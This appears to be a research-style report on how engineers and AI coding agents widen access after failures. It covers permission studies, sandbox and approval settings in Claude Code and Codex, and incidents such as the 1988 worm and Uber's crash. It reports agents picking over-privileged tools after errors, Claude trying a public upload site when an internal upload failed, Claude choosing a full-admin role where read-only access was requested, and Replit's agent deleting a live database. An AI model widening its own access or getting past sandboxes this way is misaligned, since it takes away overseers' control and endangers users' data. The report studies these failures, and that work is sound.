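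Accident studies also select cases that ended in failure. Rasmussen cites Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as cases in which organisations moved towards disaster under pressure to cut costs. But if defences had weakened in nine out of ten organisations that had accidents, and also in nine out of ten that had none, weakened defences would not help predict who would have an accident. Hollnagel objects in *The ETTO Principle* to the neglect of ordinary, successful work, and rejects the assumption that successes and failures have different origins.

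This is a serious problem for the claim that drift causes accidents, but a much smaller one for the claim that drift happens. If safe organisations also relax their rules, drift is even more common than the accident studies suggest. Rasmussen had some evidence of drift in normal operations, since researchers had repeatedly found nuclear plant operators modifying their instructions. The theories give stronger support to the claim that repairs widen access than to the claim that the extra access leads to harm.

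The second shuttle disaster is less independent support than it appears. Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to both accidents. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so the finding partly reflects the same researcher applying the same theory, though to a different fault 17 years later.

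Some loosening is also correct. Rasmussen observed that people write rules for one task at a time, but workers have to handle several at once, so following every rule to the letter can bring work to a halt, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. In *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, Leemann (2011) draws a similar lesson from Snook, that behaviour loosens when procedures are too tight. An engineer who adds a missing host to METR's list so that a model can download has corrected an incomplete list, and if that counted as drift, the theory would fit every change.

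Permissions allow a better test than most industrial rules do, because engineers can compare the access they granted with the access a task used. If the two roughly match, the engineer has corrected the restriction. If the task needed two hosts and the engineer allowed the entire internet, the repair went too far, even if the original rule was bad. Some exceptions can be justified without contradicting the theories, which need only predict that failures will lead people to grant more access than the task requires and that nobody will remove the excess.

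These theories disagree about what would help. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. This might even be safer than requiring a large margin, which people under pressure would erode unpredictably. A test team could make the boundary visible by displaying every open connection and who opened it. But people at NASA could see the O-ring damage and decided it was acceptable. Visibility should help most where engineers do not know about the extra access, as in Snook's kind of drift, and least where they know about it and have stopped worrying.

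NASA's later history is inconclusive. After Challenger, the agency set up systems to record every anomaly and track trends, but it never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had recommended. A few days after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had struck the shuttle. He said "We were comfortable with it" and discounted the foam as a probable cause.

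## Studies of how engineers respond when access is refused

If the theories of drift are right, people who run into a restriction should often grant more access than they need to get past it. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in server administrators and app developers, and more recently in coding agents and their users. The people they studied were not running AI evaluations, but many were in a similar position because they had to get something working and the error message did not show why it was failing.

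### Trial and error on servers

The figure of 38.1% for insecure repairs comes from Xu and colleagues, who studied how administrators resolved refusals. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) explains that the cases came from online forums and mailing lists, and reports that 87.0% of the administrators checked the logs but only 1.6% looked at the source code. When the logs did not explain the refusal, many administrators changed settings until the error went away. Xu and colleagues trace many of the insecure repairs to this trial and error, and argue that poor feedback from the software is a fundamental reason for it.

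In one case, a user could not download a file from a server running vsftpd, a file-sharing program. A setting called deny_file was blocking the download, but the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened access to more users. Failed fixes like these can leave a server less secure if nobody undoes them.

Other people's advice can make matters worse. In *Multiview*, Shen and colleagues cite a question about an access refusal on the Apache web server. The answer with the most votes was to turn off access control completely.

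People tend to ask for help online when a problem is hard, so the 38.1% figure probably overstates how often administrators make insecure repairs in general. It may be more accurate for refusals that give no reason, such as the failed connections on METR's Hawk platform.

### What happens when the error message improves

Shen and colleagues tested the explanation about feedback in an experiment with 32 professionals. Each participant had to fix six real problems, three in vsftpd and three in the PostgreSQL database, with up to 30 minutes for each. The researchers randomly gave half the participants the original error messages and the other half clearer ones that included details such as the setting responsible for the problem. Participants with the original messages made 27 insecure repairs in 96 tasks, while those with the clearer messages made one.

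The 27 insecure repairs fall into a few types. (A schema, in the table below, is a named group of tables and functions in a database.)

| Repair | Number | What it also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Granting all privileges on tables, functions or a schema | 18 | Actions the task did not need, such as deleting data |
| Granting one privilege on every table or function in a schema | 2 | The same action on unrelated tables or functions |
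| Deleting the setting that applied each user's own configuration | 4 | Anything those configurations had restricted |
| Deleting the list of permitted users | 2 | Logins by every user |
| Opening a configuration file to everyone | 1 | Changes to the file by any user of the system |

Two-thirds of them therefore used PostgreSQL's option to grant ALL privileges, which saves effort in the same way as the asterisk in Hawk's list of hosts. In one problem, the user needed only the REFERENCES privilege, which lets one table link to another, but the original message did not name it. Some participants tried more familiar privileges first and granted everything when those failed. Eight of the 16 participants with the original messages granted ALL.

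PostgreSQL has 12 distinct privileges. Someone who granted them one at a time, in random order, would need 6.5 attempts on average to find a single missing one, but could grant all 12 in one attempt. If the error message names the missing privilege, granting only that one also takes one attempt.

In another problem, the message reported an issue with the owner of "the config file" without identifying the file, so participants mistakenly looked in the default one. Nine of the 16 ran out of time and six made insecure repairs. If nobody did both, only one person solved the problem safely.

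Poor messages are common even in mature software. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, at default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where each program could refuse access produced no log message. The messages that did exist often left out who was refused, what they tried to do, or which data they tried to reach. Programmers could usually have included these details easily, because the same function already held them.

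The experiment has limits. Each participant contributed up to six repairs, so the 96 tasks were not independent, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool. Participants worked on practice servers with no real data to protect, which may have made them careless, but they also had no colleagues waiting for a result. Even so, the difference between 27 and one is very large for a change in wording.

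Shen and colleagues report a second experiment in *Multiview*, in which participants could search the web, as they would at work. Eleven professionals and nine graduate students worked on five problems. For some of the problems, each participant received a report listing possible repairs and the access each would allow. A security expert judged the repairs insecure in 22 of the 50 attempts made without the report and in one of the 50 made with it.

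One problem closely resembled that of Alice, the volunteer who needed one year's applications. Seven of the ten people without the report made a security mistake. Four participants added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, which could also read financial records, and two let every student see the applications. Two loosened the folder's permissions, although those permissions had not caused the refusal.

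In another problem, the log correctly showed that permissions were missing somewhere along the path to a file, but not in which directory. Three participants searched for the message online and copied commands that gave every user of the system access to all the directories on the path. An accurate message is evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes if people still have to work out the narrow fix themselves. Nobody made a security mistake on the easiest problem, with or without the report.

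Only one participant who had the report made an insecure repair, also by adding someone to the admission officers' group. That participant followed intuition and ignored the report's section on consequences.

### Certificate checks that stayed off

The server studies show how people choose a repair, but not whether they later reverse it. Interviews with app developers give some evidence on that. When an app connects to a server, it checks the server's certificate to make sure the server isn't an impostor. An app that accepts any certificate still encrypts its traffic, but may be sending it to an attacker who can decrypt it. In *The most dangerous code in the world*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues found that these checks were completely broken in many security-critical programs, including Amazon and PayPal payment software.

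In *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013) asked developers how faulty SSL checks had ended up in their apps. They had examined 100 Android apps and 150 iPhone apps, found 82 with faulty checks, and contacted the 78 developers responsible. Of these, 39 replied and 14 agreed to an interview.

Five of the 14 developers had switched off certificate checks during development. Their test servers used self-signed certificates, which are free and easy to make but which apps reject by default. To stop the errors, the developers wrote code that accepted every certificate, or copied such code from online forums, and then forgot to remove it before releasing the app.

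These five cases are unusually good evidence of debugging pressure because the developers described both the failure and their reason for switching off the check. Published accounts of AI incidents usually leave out both. A narrower fix was also available. Fahl and colleagues note that Georgiev's team recommended adding the test server's certificate authority to a temporary list of trusted ones, so the app would still reject any authority not on the list.

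Other developers deliberately accepted every certificate for reasons that had little to do with testing. Some wanted to avoid paying for a certificate, and others had customers who used self-signed ones. One developer wanted to warn users about suspicious certificates, but Android had no ready-made warning, and "it was a lot easier to simply accept all self-signed certificates". Accepting them all exposed every user of the app to accommodate the few who needed the exception. Two of the iPhone developers had unknowingly relied on faulty software frameworks.

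The proportion, five in 14, is weak evidence about developers in general. Fahl and colleagues started from faulty apps, so they would have missed anyone who turned the checks off for testing and remembered to turn them back on. Even if the 14 were a random sample of developers with faulty apps, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 61%. But the 14 volunteered to discuss a security mistake, and many of those who refused cited constraints from their legal departments.

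Three months after warning the developers, the researchers downloaded the apps again. Of the 78 developers, 51 had not fixed the problem, 21 had, and six no longer had their apps available. Nine of the 21 who fixed it had received direct help from the researchers. Even among the 14 who gave interviews, five had not fixed their apps.

Fahl and colleagues concluded that better education would not solve the problem. They proposed a setting that turns the check off for one app on the developer's own phone, so that forgetting to turn it back on would put no users at risk.

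### Developers who approve what agents ask

Coding agents may ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so a developer who uses one can face many such requests in a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers on how they handle these requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful engineers may think the code is what needs checking and see permission requests as interruptions, but an agent's command can do damage before anyone reads the code.

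Developers who had heard of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. After this adjustment, the odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among developers who knew of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). For example, if 40% of developers who had heard of no incidents approved without close review, about 65% of those who had heard of incidents would do so.

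The survey also included 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

The survey does not establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. It was conducted at a single point in time and relied on developers' own accounts, and the adjustment may have missed differences in their work. People who approve many requests may also pay more attention to news about agents. The survey measured how closely people reviewed requests, not how often they turn the prompts off or whether they do so after a failure. Its results do weaken the idea that warnings alone would make engineers more careful about access.

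### When the agent meets the failure

AI agents increasingly encounter errors before any person does, and they may have several tools for getting past them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. It covers eight domains and records the agent's first choice and what it does after a tool temporarily fails. Mainstream agents commonly chose tools with more privileges than the task required, and did so more often after temporary failures.

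*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has some standard tools and three with higher privileges, any one of which can complete the task. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, so the agent could succeed by trying again. Across eleven models, agents often chose over-privileged tools, and did so more often after failures.

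Suppose an agent has to look up a customer's address and has two limited search tools and an administrator's console. If the first search fails and the agent goes straight to the console, the benchmark counts this as an over-privileged choice because the agent had not tried the other search tool. The benchmark is fairly lenient. It would not count the choice as over-privileged if the agent had tried both search tools first, even if retrying either one would have worked. The later experiment also recorded any use of a high-privilege tool, which would include this case.

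That experiment tested whether agents would choose tools better if they could see how much privilege each one had. Labels showing this reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model where such use was frequent enough to measure. Irrelevant information in the same format did not help, so the improvement did not come just from giving the agent more to read. The labels worked better with an added instruction to follow least privilege. In the earlier benchmark, such an instruction alone had helped only a little once failures accumulated.

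As in the finding about administrators, failures led to broader access, and better information reduced it. But the agents chose among tools they already had permission to use rather than removing a restriction. The errors were also temporary, and an agent might respond differently to a clear refusal, such as a sandbox that blocks a connection however often the agent tries.

General safety training did not reliably teach agents to choose the least powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that additional training aimed at this choice substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools without harming general abilities. Good behaviour on ordinary safety tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep its repairs narrow when engineers let it repair a test environment.

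### Lack of information, time or concern

The evidence is strongest for lack of information as a cause of insecure repairs. Shen and colleagues randomly varied the error messages engineers saw, and insecure repairs almost disappeared when the messages were more informative. In a summary published by the Internet Society, researchers who studied how cloud operators get help online also recommend better feedback about access control.

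But better information also saves time, so the two causes are hard to separate. In the experiment with clearer messages, participants diagnosed problems 64.2% faster on average. They may have made narrow repairs because they understood the problem, or because the narrow repair was now the quickest. Both experiments gave everyone the same 30-minute limit, so neither shows what a tighter deadline would do. To find out, researchers could keep the error messages the same and vary the deadline.

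So far, the evidence about time comes mostly from people's accounts of their work. In *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, Bondar and Assal (2026) interviewed seven system administrators and surveyed 124. Security was usually among their main concerns, but it competed with other priorities. The study dealt with fixing known vulnerabilities rather than restoring access, though the same person often does both. These accounts also fit the idea of a compliance budget.

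Lack of concern has the weakest support as a general explanation. Ten of the 14 developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed accepted help, and seven went beyond repairing the check by limiting their apps to certificates they had chosen. Only one thought insecure connections were not serious. The low repair rate among all 78 developers may reflect less concern, but it could equally reflect a lack of time or skill. The maker of one banking app needed two attempts to fix it, even after the researchers had sent the company the code.

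Some developers cared about security but misunderstood the threat. One inspected the app's traffic with a network analysis tool, saw that it was encrypted, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The danger was that the wrong party might be receiving the traffic, which that test could not reveal.

Forgetting is a separate cause of checks staying off. Three of the five developers who had switched off checks for testing recognised the danger when the researchers explained it. They had known what they were changing and why, so a clearer error message would not have reminded them to switch the checks back on.

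## Measured permissions in deployed software and coding agents

If engineers often grant too much access and forget to withdraw it, deployed software should have many permissions it never uses. Researchers have found many such permissions in phone apps, automated workflows and cloud applications, although debugging is only one of several possible causes. Coding agents offer another kind of evidence because their makers can record how users respond when an agent asks for more access.

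### How researchers measure excess access

To measure excess access, researchers list the permissions a program holds and subtract the ones it needs. A configuration file usually shows which permissions the program holds, but it is harder to establish which ones it needs. Some researchers run the program and record what it does, which can make a rarely used permission look unnecessary. If a program makes one backup a year, for example, a week of recording would probably not show that it needs access to the backup server. Others read the code to find every protected operation the program could perform. This catches the yearly backup, but it can miss operations inside third-party components, and it counts permissions as needed even if only old code that never runs would use them.

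*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a task-management application made up of five small programs, called functions, that share a database. The application's developers gave all five functions the same six permissions, though each needed only one, so 25 of the 30 grants (83.3%) were excess. For instance, the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

### Android apps

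*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) studied 940 apps for Android 2.2, a version that asked users to accept all of an app's permissions at installation. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements of only 78 methods (operations an app can call). The researchers modified the operating system to log every permission check, ran automated tests, and found 1,259 methods that required a permission. They then built a tool to compare each app's requested permissions with the operations in its code.

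In a manual check of 40 apps, three of the 42 permissions the tool had flagged as unnecessary turned out to be needed, a false-positive rate of 7%. The tool found unnecessary permissions in 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%.

The excess was usually small. The tool flagged 32.7% of the 795 apps it could fully analyse. Of these, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to request the right permissions but misunderstood the system. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested camera access just opened the phone's own camera app, which already had access.

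One unnecessary permission, ACCESS_MOCK_LOCATION, did come from testing. It lets developers give an app a false location, which they normally need only for tests. About 5% of the flagged apps, or roughly 13 of the 795, still requested it after release. Other leftovers from testing would be harder to recognise, because a forgotten permission to use the internet looks the same as one requested by mistake. Even the false-location permission shows only that developers forgot to remove it. They may have added it for a planned test rather than to fix a failure.

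### GitHub workflows

GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, lets developers set up workflows that automatically test or publish their code when it changes. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects and found that 99.8% had more access than they should, because they could change the project's code as well as read it.

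GitHub's default setting explains nearly all of this. Workflows received write access unless their developers specified otherwise, and only 900 workflows (0.2%) specified any permissions. Of those, 62% were limited to reading. GitLab, a rival service, did not let workflows change code by default, so a developer who never thought about permissions would have granted excess access only on GitHub.

The 99.8% figure is also somewhat too high as a measure of unneeded access. Koishybayev and colleagues assumed that workflows should hardly ever change code, but they found their projects by looking for activity from GitHub's automated account. That method favours projects whose workflows do more than run tests, and some of those workflows probably needed write access.

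Developers still often leave permissions unspecified. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71.2% of the workflows it covers did not specify them. The earlier figure was 99.8%, but the two samples differ, so comparing them doesn't show how much developers' habits have changed.

GitHub assigns permissions to a whole job, which is a series of steps, so even careful developers cannot always avoid giving a step more access than it needs. *Granite* (2025) gives the example of a job in which one step only reads the project's code and another needs to write to pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. A developer who follows GitHub's advice and declares just those two permissions still gives both to every step.

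### Cloud applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta did a similar study of 789 open-source applications built for Amazon's cloud service. Their tool analyzed each application's code to identify the cloud operations it performed, then compared the permissions those operations needed with the ones its developers had granted. It found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The median number of permissions granted was nine, while the median number required was one.

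The averages are much further apart, at 683 permissions granted and 2.4 required, mostly because of 184 applications whose developers had used wildcards, symbols that allow every matching action, like the asterisk in METR's list of hosts. These applications made up 23% of the sample but held about 98% of all the permissions. The medians are a better guide to a typical application, both because of this skew and because the paper's introduction gives different averages, 418.75 and 1.55.

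In 88.6% of the applications, developers had written one set of permissions for all the functions. A single set is quicker to write, but it added to the excess permissions because a permission added for one function goes to all of them. Twelve applications had permissions that an attacker could use to avoid detection, for instance by turning off logging, and none of the twelve needed them.

The tool can miss operations that go through third-party components and so count a necessary permission as excess. It also assumes that some permissions are needed even when it cannot see the code using them, so it may undercount the excess. The researchers tried to test the reduced permissions on five applications but could not deploy one of them. Across the other four, the reduction broke one function, which relied on a third-party component.

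All the applications came from public projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Some may be demonstrations that nobody uses with real data, so their developers would have had less reason to limit access.

### What change histories could add

Some of this unneeded access probably came from debugging. *CloudFix* (2025) describes a common workaround in which cloud administrators grant broad permissions to avoid unintended refusals and then narrow them step by step. An administrator who stopped after granting the broad permissions would leave the kind of unneeded permissions that Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured.

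Developers can also create the same excess by requesting access for a feature they never build, or by keeping access after they remove a feature. In one application, Yeboah-Duako and Datta found 126 grants for an image-recognition service that the code never called. In another, 517 of 570 grants were for a tool that installs new versions of software, which the running application did not need. Android developers had an incentive to request permissions early, because phones did not automatically install updates that added permissions.

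Access can also grow without the developer doing anything. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy meant to give access only to information about the files. A researcher who later found that permission might easily have blamed the customer.

All three teams examined programs at one point in time, so they could not see when developers had added each permission or what had gone wrong just beforehand. Version histories of Android apps show that popular apps tended to gain permissions over time, and that a growing share had permissions they didn't use. This pattern fits permission creep, the gradual growth of standing access beyond what current tasks need, but doesn't show why developers added any particular permission.

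GitHub would be a good place to look for the reasons workflows have extra access, because it records changes to workflow files and the results of recent runs. Suppose a run fails because it lacks permission to publish a package. Twelve minutes later, a developer gives the workflow write access to everything and describes the change as "fix build." The next run succeeds, and the access stays for two years. The history would show the failure, the repair and how long the extra access lasted.

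Researchers would also need to compare the timing of changes that widened access with the timing of other changes. If 60% of the widening changes came within an hour of a failed run, but so did 55% of the others, the timing would be little evidence of debugging pressure. Researchers could also compare the new permission with the one named in the error message. A repair that granted much more than the named permission would be strong evidence of debugging pressure, especially if nobody later narrowed the access.

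### When a sandbox blocks a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the developer's computer. Its sandbox limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach, but is off by default. When the sandbox blocks a connection, the model receives the name of the blocked host and may run the command again outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026.

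In manual mode, the user must approve a rerun outside the sandbox, and in auto mode a classifier that looks for dangerous actions makes that decision. The "bypass permissions" setting lets the agent leave the sandbox without approval, while "don't ask" blocks every attempt to leave. Users can also turn off these reruns completely, and organisations can do so for all their employees.

Rerunning a command is one way to get past a block, and the alternatives differ in how much they allow and for how long.

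| User's choice | What the agent can then do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a rerun outside the sandbox | Run one command with the user's full access | Until the command finishes |
| Permanently allow a host | Connect to that host from sandboxed commands | Until someone removes the host |
| Allow another folder | Write to that folder from sandboxed commands | Until someone removes the folder |
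| Exclude a type of command from the sandbox | Run every matching command with the user's full access | Until someone removes the exclusion |

Approving a rerun gives the agent broad access for a short time, while allowing a host gives it narrow access that persists. A user can avoid both broad and persistent access by allowing a host just once, an option that Anthropic's May 2026 documentation describes. The agent then has to interrupt the user again the next time it needs that host.

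Rules that users write to avoid approval prompts can permit more than they intend. Suppose a developer gets tired of approving downloads and adds a rule allowing every command that begins with "curl", a common download tool. If the sandbox later blocks a curl command for contacting an unapproved host, the model can rerun it outside the sandbox without asking the developer, because the rule also approves the rerun.

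By default, Claude Code also continues without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing. This keeps people working, but it is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Users can set it to stop instead.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. It can request permission to act outside its sandbox, and users can let a second agent decide, based on what the user wanted and what harm might follow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests this reviewer handles, including blocked network connections and attempts to edit files outside the permitted folders. Turning on the reviewer changes who decides on these requests but does not open the network or add any permitted folders.

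Codex users can make an exception permanent by writing a rule that lets commands that start a certain way run outside the sandbox. They can also let the agent change files in additional folders. When users need a different boundary, OpenAI recommends adjusting the default settings instead of relying on one-off exceptions. This reduces interruptions, but access granted for a temporary need stays in place. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires Codex to stay in the sandbox when its own staff use it, lets it connect to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

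Repeated requests for approval can lead people to remove restrictions. According to Claw Times, OpenAI found that some of its developers responded by giving Codex full access, writing overly broad rules or approving actions they did not understand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly reports that engineers at the company Gusto had grown so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite these problems as reasons to use their automatic reviewers, so they have an interest in describing them. Still, the compliance budget would predict this behaviour.

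An automatic classifier that reviews an agent's actions can also stop it from making a bad repair. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. On another occasion, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both attempts. The first is the closer example of debugging pressure, because Claude turned to a public site after the internal upload failed.

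### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably for routine, harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not alarming by itself. Anthropic's figures combine routine requests with those that follow a blocked command, so they do not show how often users widen access to fix a failure.

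Many users also give approval in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all, while another 43% allowed any command that started a program such as Python. A rule that allows Python is broad because Python can run whatever code the agent writes, including code that starts other programs. If both percentages refer to all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits.

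The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Sandboxing can also reduce interruptions, because Anthropic designed Claude Code to run sandboxed commands without a prompt. A developer who mostly edits and tests code in one folder may see few prompts, while one who keeps contacting new hosts will see many more. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, so many users now see prompts only when the classifier cannot resolve a problem.

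Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. In the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributes this increase to "a steady accumulation of trust" and adds that Claude Code's default at the time required approval for each action, so part of the change may come from people gradually adjusting the product to their preferences.

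People who reach 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start. Users who distrust the agent may give up after a week, so the remaining users would be more trusting on average. Automatic approval could then become more common among experienced users even if no individual had changed. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing and how much comes from distrustful users leaving.

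### Trust or habit?

Users might approve more requests because they have learned from experience that the agent is reliable, or because they have stopped reading its requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and two users each approve 97% of the requests. A careful user rejects all 20 dangerous requests and 10 harmless ones. The other user rejects 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.6 dangerous ones.

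Anthropic provides some evidence that users still pay attention to the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. They reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the high rejection rate does not show that they are looking for danger.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for newer users, according to Anthropic's data. This supports the idea that people replace step-by-step approval with supervision by interruption. Interruption is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and irreversible, such as the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in 2025.

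An experiment provides better evidence of habituation. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

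The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. None of this easily explains the decline during a session, although testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

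Studies of code review support the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

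Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review, with the average falling from 1.01 in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that people were inspecting the code less closely. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they think reflects a longer queue more than slower reading.

Better code from the agents could also explain the fall in comments, because reviewers have less to say about code they approve. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and the agents received updates during the study. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of declining effort in the language of reviewers' comments and found no matching change. It suggests that the shift in approvals may be too small to show up in the wording.

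Trust and habit may both contribute. An experienced user can be right that nearly every request is safe and still miss the rare one that isn't. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. Reading all 10,000 would take almost 28 hours, and the user could still miss the dangerous one. A developer working on a disposable project might reasonably decide this isn't worth the time. That decision is much harder to justify in a test of a capable agent, where outsiders could be harmed and an unusual request may be what the testers need to see.

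## Incidents from tests and repairs on live systems, 1988 to 2025

Counts of permissions and approvals show how much access people grant, but not what happens when a loosened restriction leads to harm. Five incidents between 1988 and 2025 provide some evidence about that. In each, people were testing or repairing a system that others depended on, and someone later explained publicly what had gone wrong. Only the last two involve AI agents, and none was an evaluation of a model. The evidence that debugging pressure was a cause is much stronger for some incidents than for others. For example, Uber's engineers switched off a protection because it interfered with their tests, while GitLab's engineers lost their data without loosening any restriction that mattered.

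### Sendmail's debugging option

In the 1980s, a program called sendmail routed email on many Unix computers. Senders normally had to name a recipient for each message, but sendmail's debugging option let them give it commands to run instead. According to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), the option let testers check that mail was reaching a site without running the address lookup routines. People used it often because sendmail was hard to configure for local conditions and most administrators knew little about how it worked. Many software vendors and administrators left the option in place on working systems.

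On 2 November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, began spreading across the internet. It spread partly by using the debugging option in the mail program sendmail to run commands. It reached thousands of machines, and some stopped working under the load of repeated infections. The worm also exploited a flaw in another program and guessed passwords, so closing the debugging option would have slowed it but might not have stopped it.

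The Berkeley programmers who maintained sendmail had a preliminary fix by the next morning, and their next version came with the debug option off by default. *Sendmail Debug Mode* reports that several people had told Berkeley about the default during an earlier release of its operating system, but the following release still had the option on.

Spafford pointed out that the new default did not help administrators who still needed the option. He suggested that sendmail require the administrator's password to enter debugging mode, which would have kept the mode available while limiting who could use it.

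The case is good evidence that a restriction can stay loose for years because loosening it helped testers, even at sites with nothing to test. It is weaker evidence of debugging pressure, because Spafford does not identify a site where someone turned the option on after mail failed. Many administrators probably received it already enabled and never thought about it.

### Uber's disabled brakes

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory systems that warn of a collision and brake automatically. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

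The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two technical reasons for the decision, which both companies confirmed. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

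Uber had also limited how its own software could brake. If avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

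The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed its response. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

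The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

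Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved much less, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph, and doing so with the higher limit Uber adopted afterwards would have reduced it to 20–25 mph.

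| Setting | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Delay before emergency braking | One second | None |
| Response to an unavoidable crash | Alert and gradual slowing | Hardest braking allowed |
| Limit on the build-up of braking | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
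| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber got Volvo's systems to work alongside its own by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority. Uber could therefore have fixed the conflict without switching Volvo's systems off, though this took additional engineering work. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but the tests were at no more than 25 mph, so the engineers' concern about false alarms may still have been justified at 45 mph.

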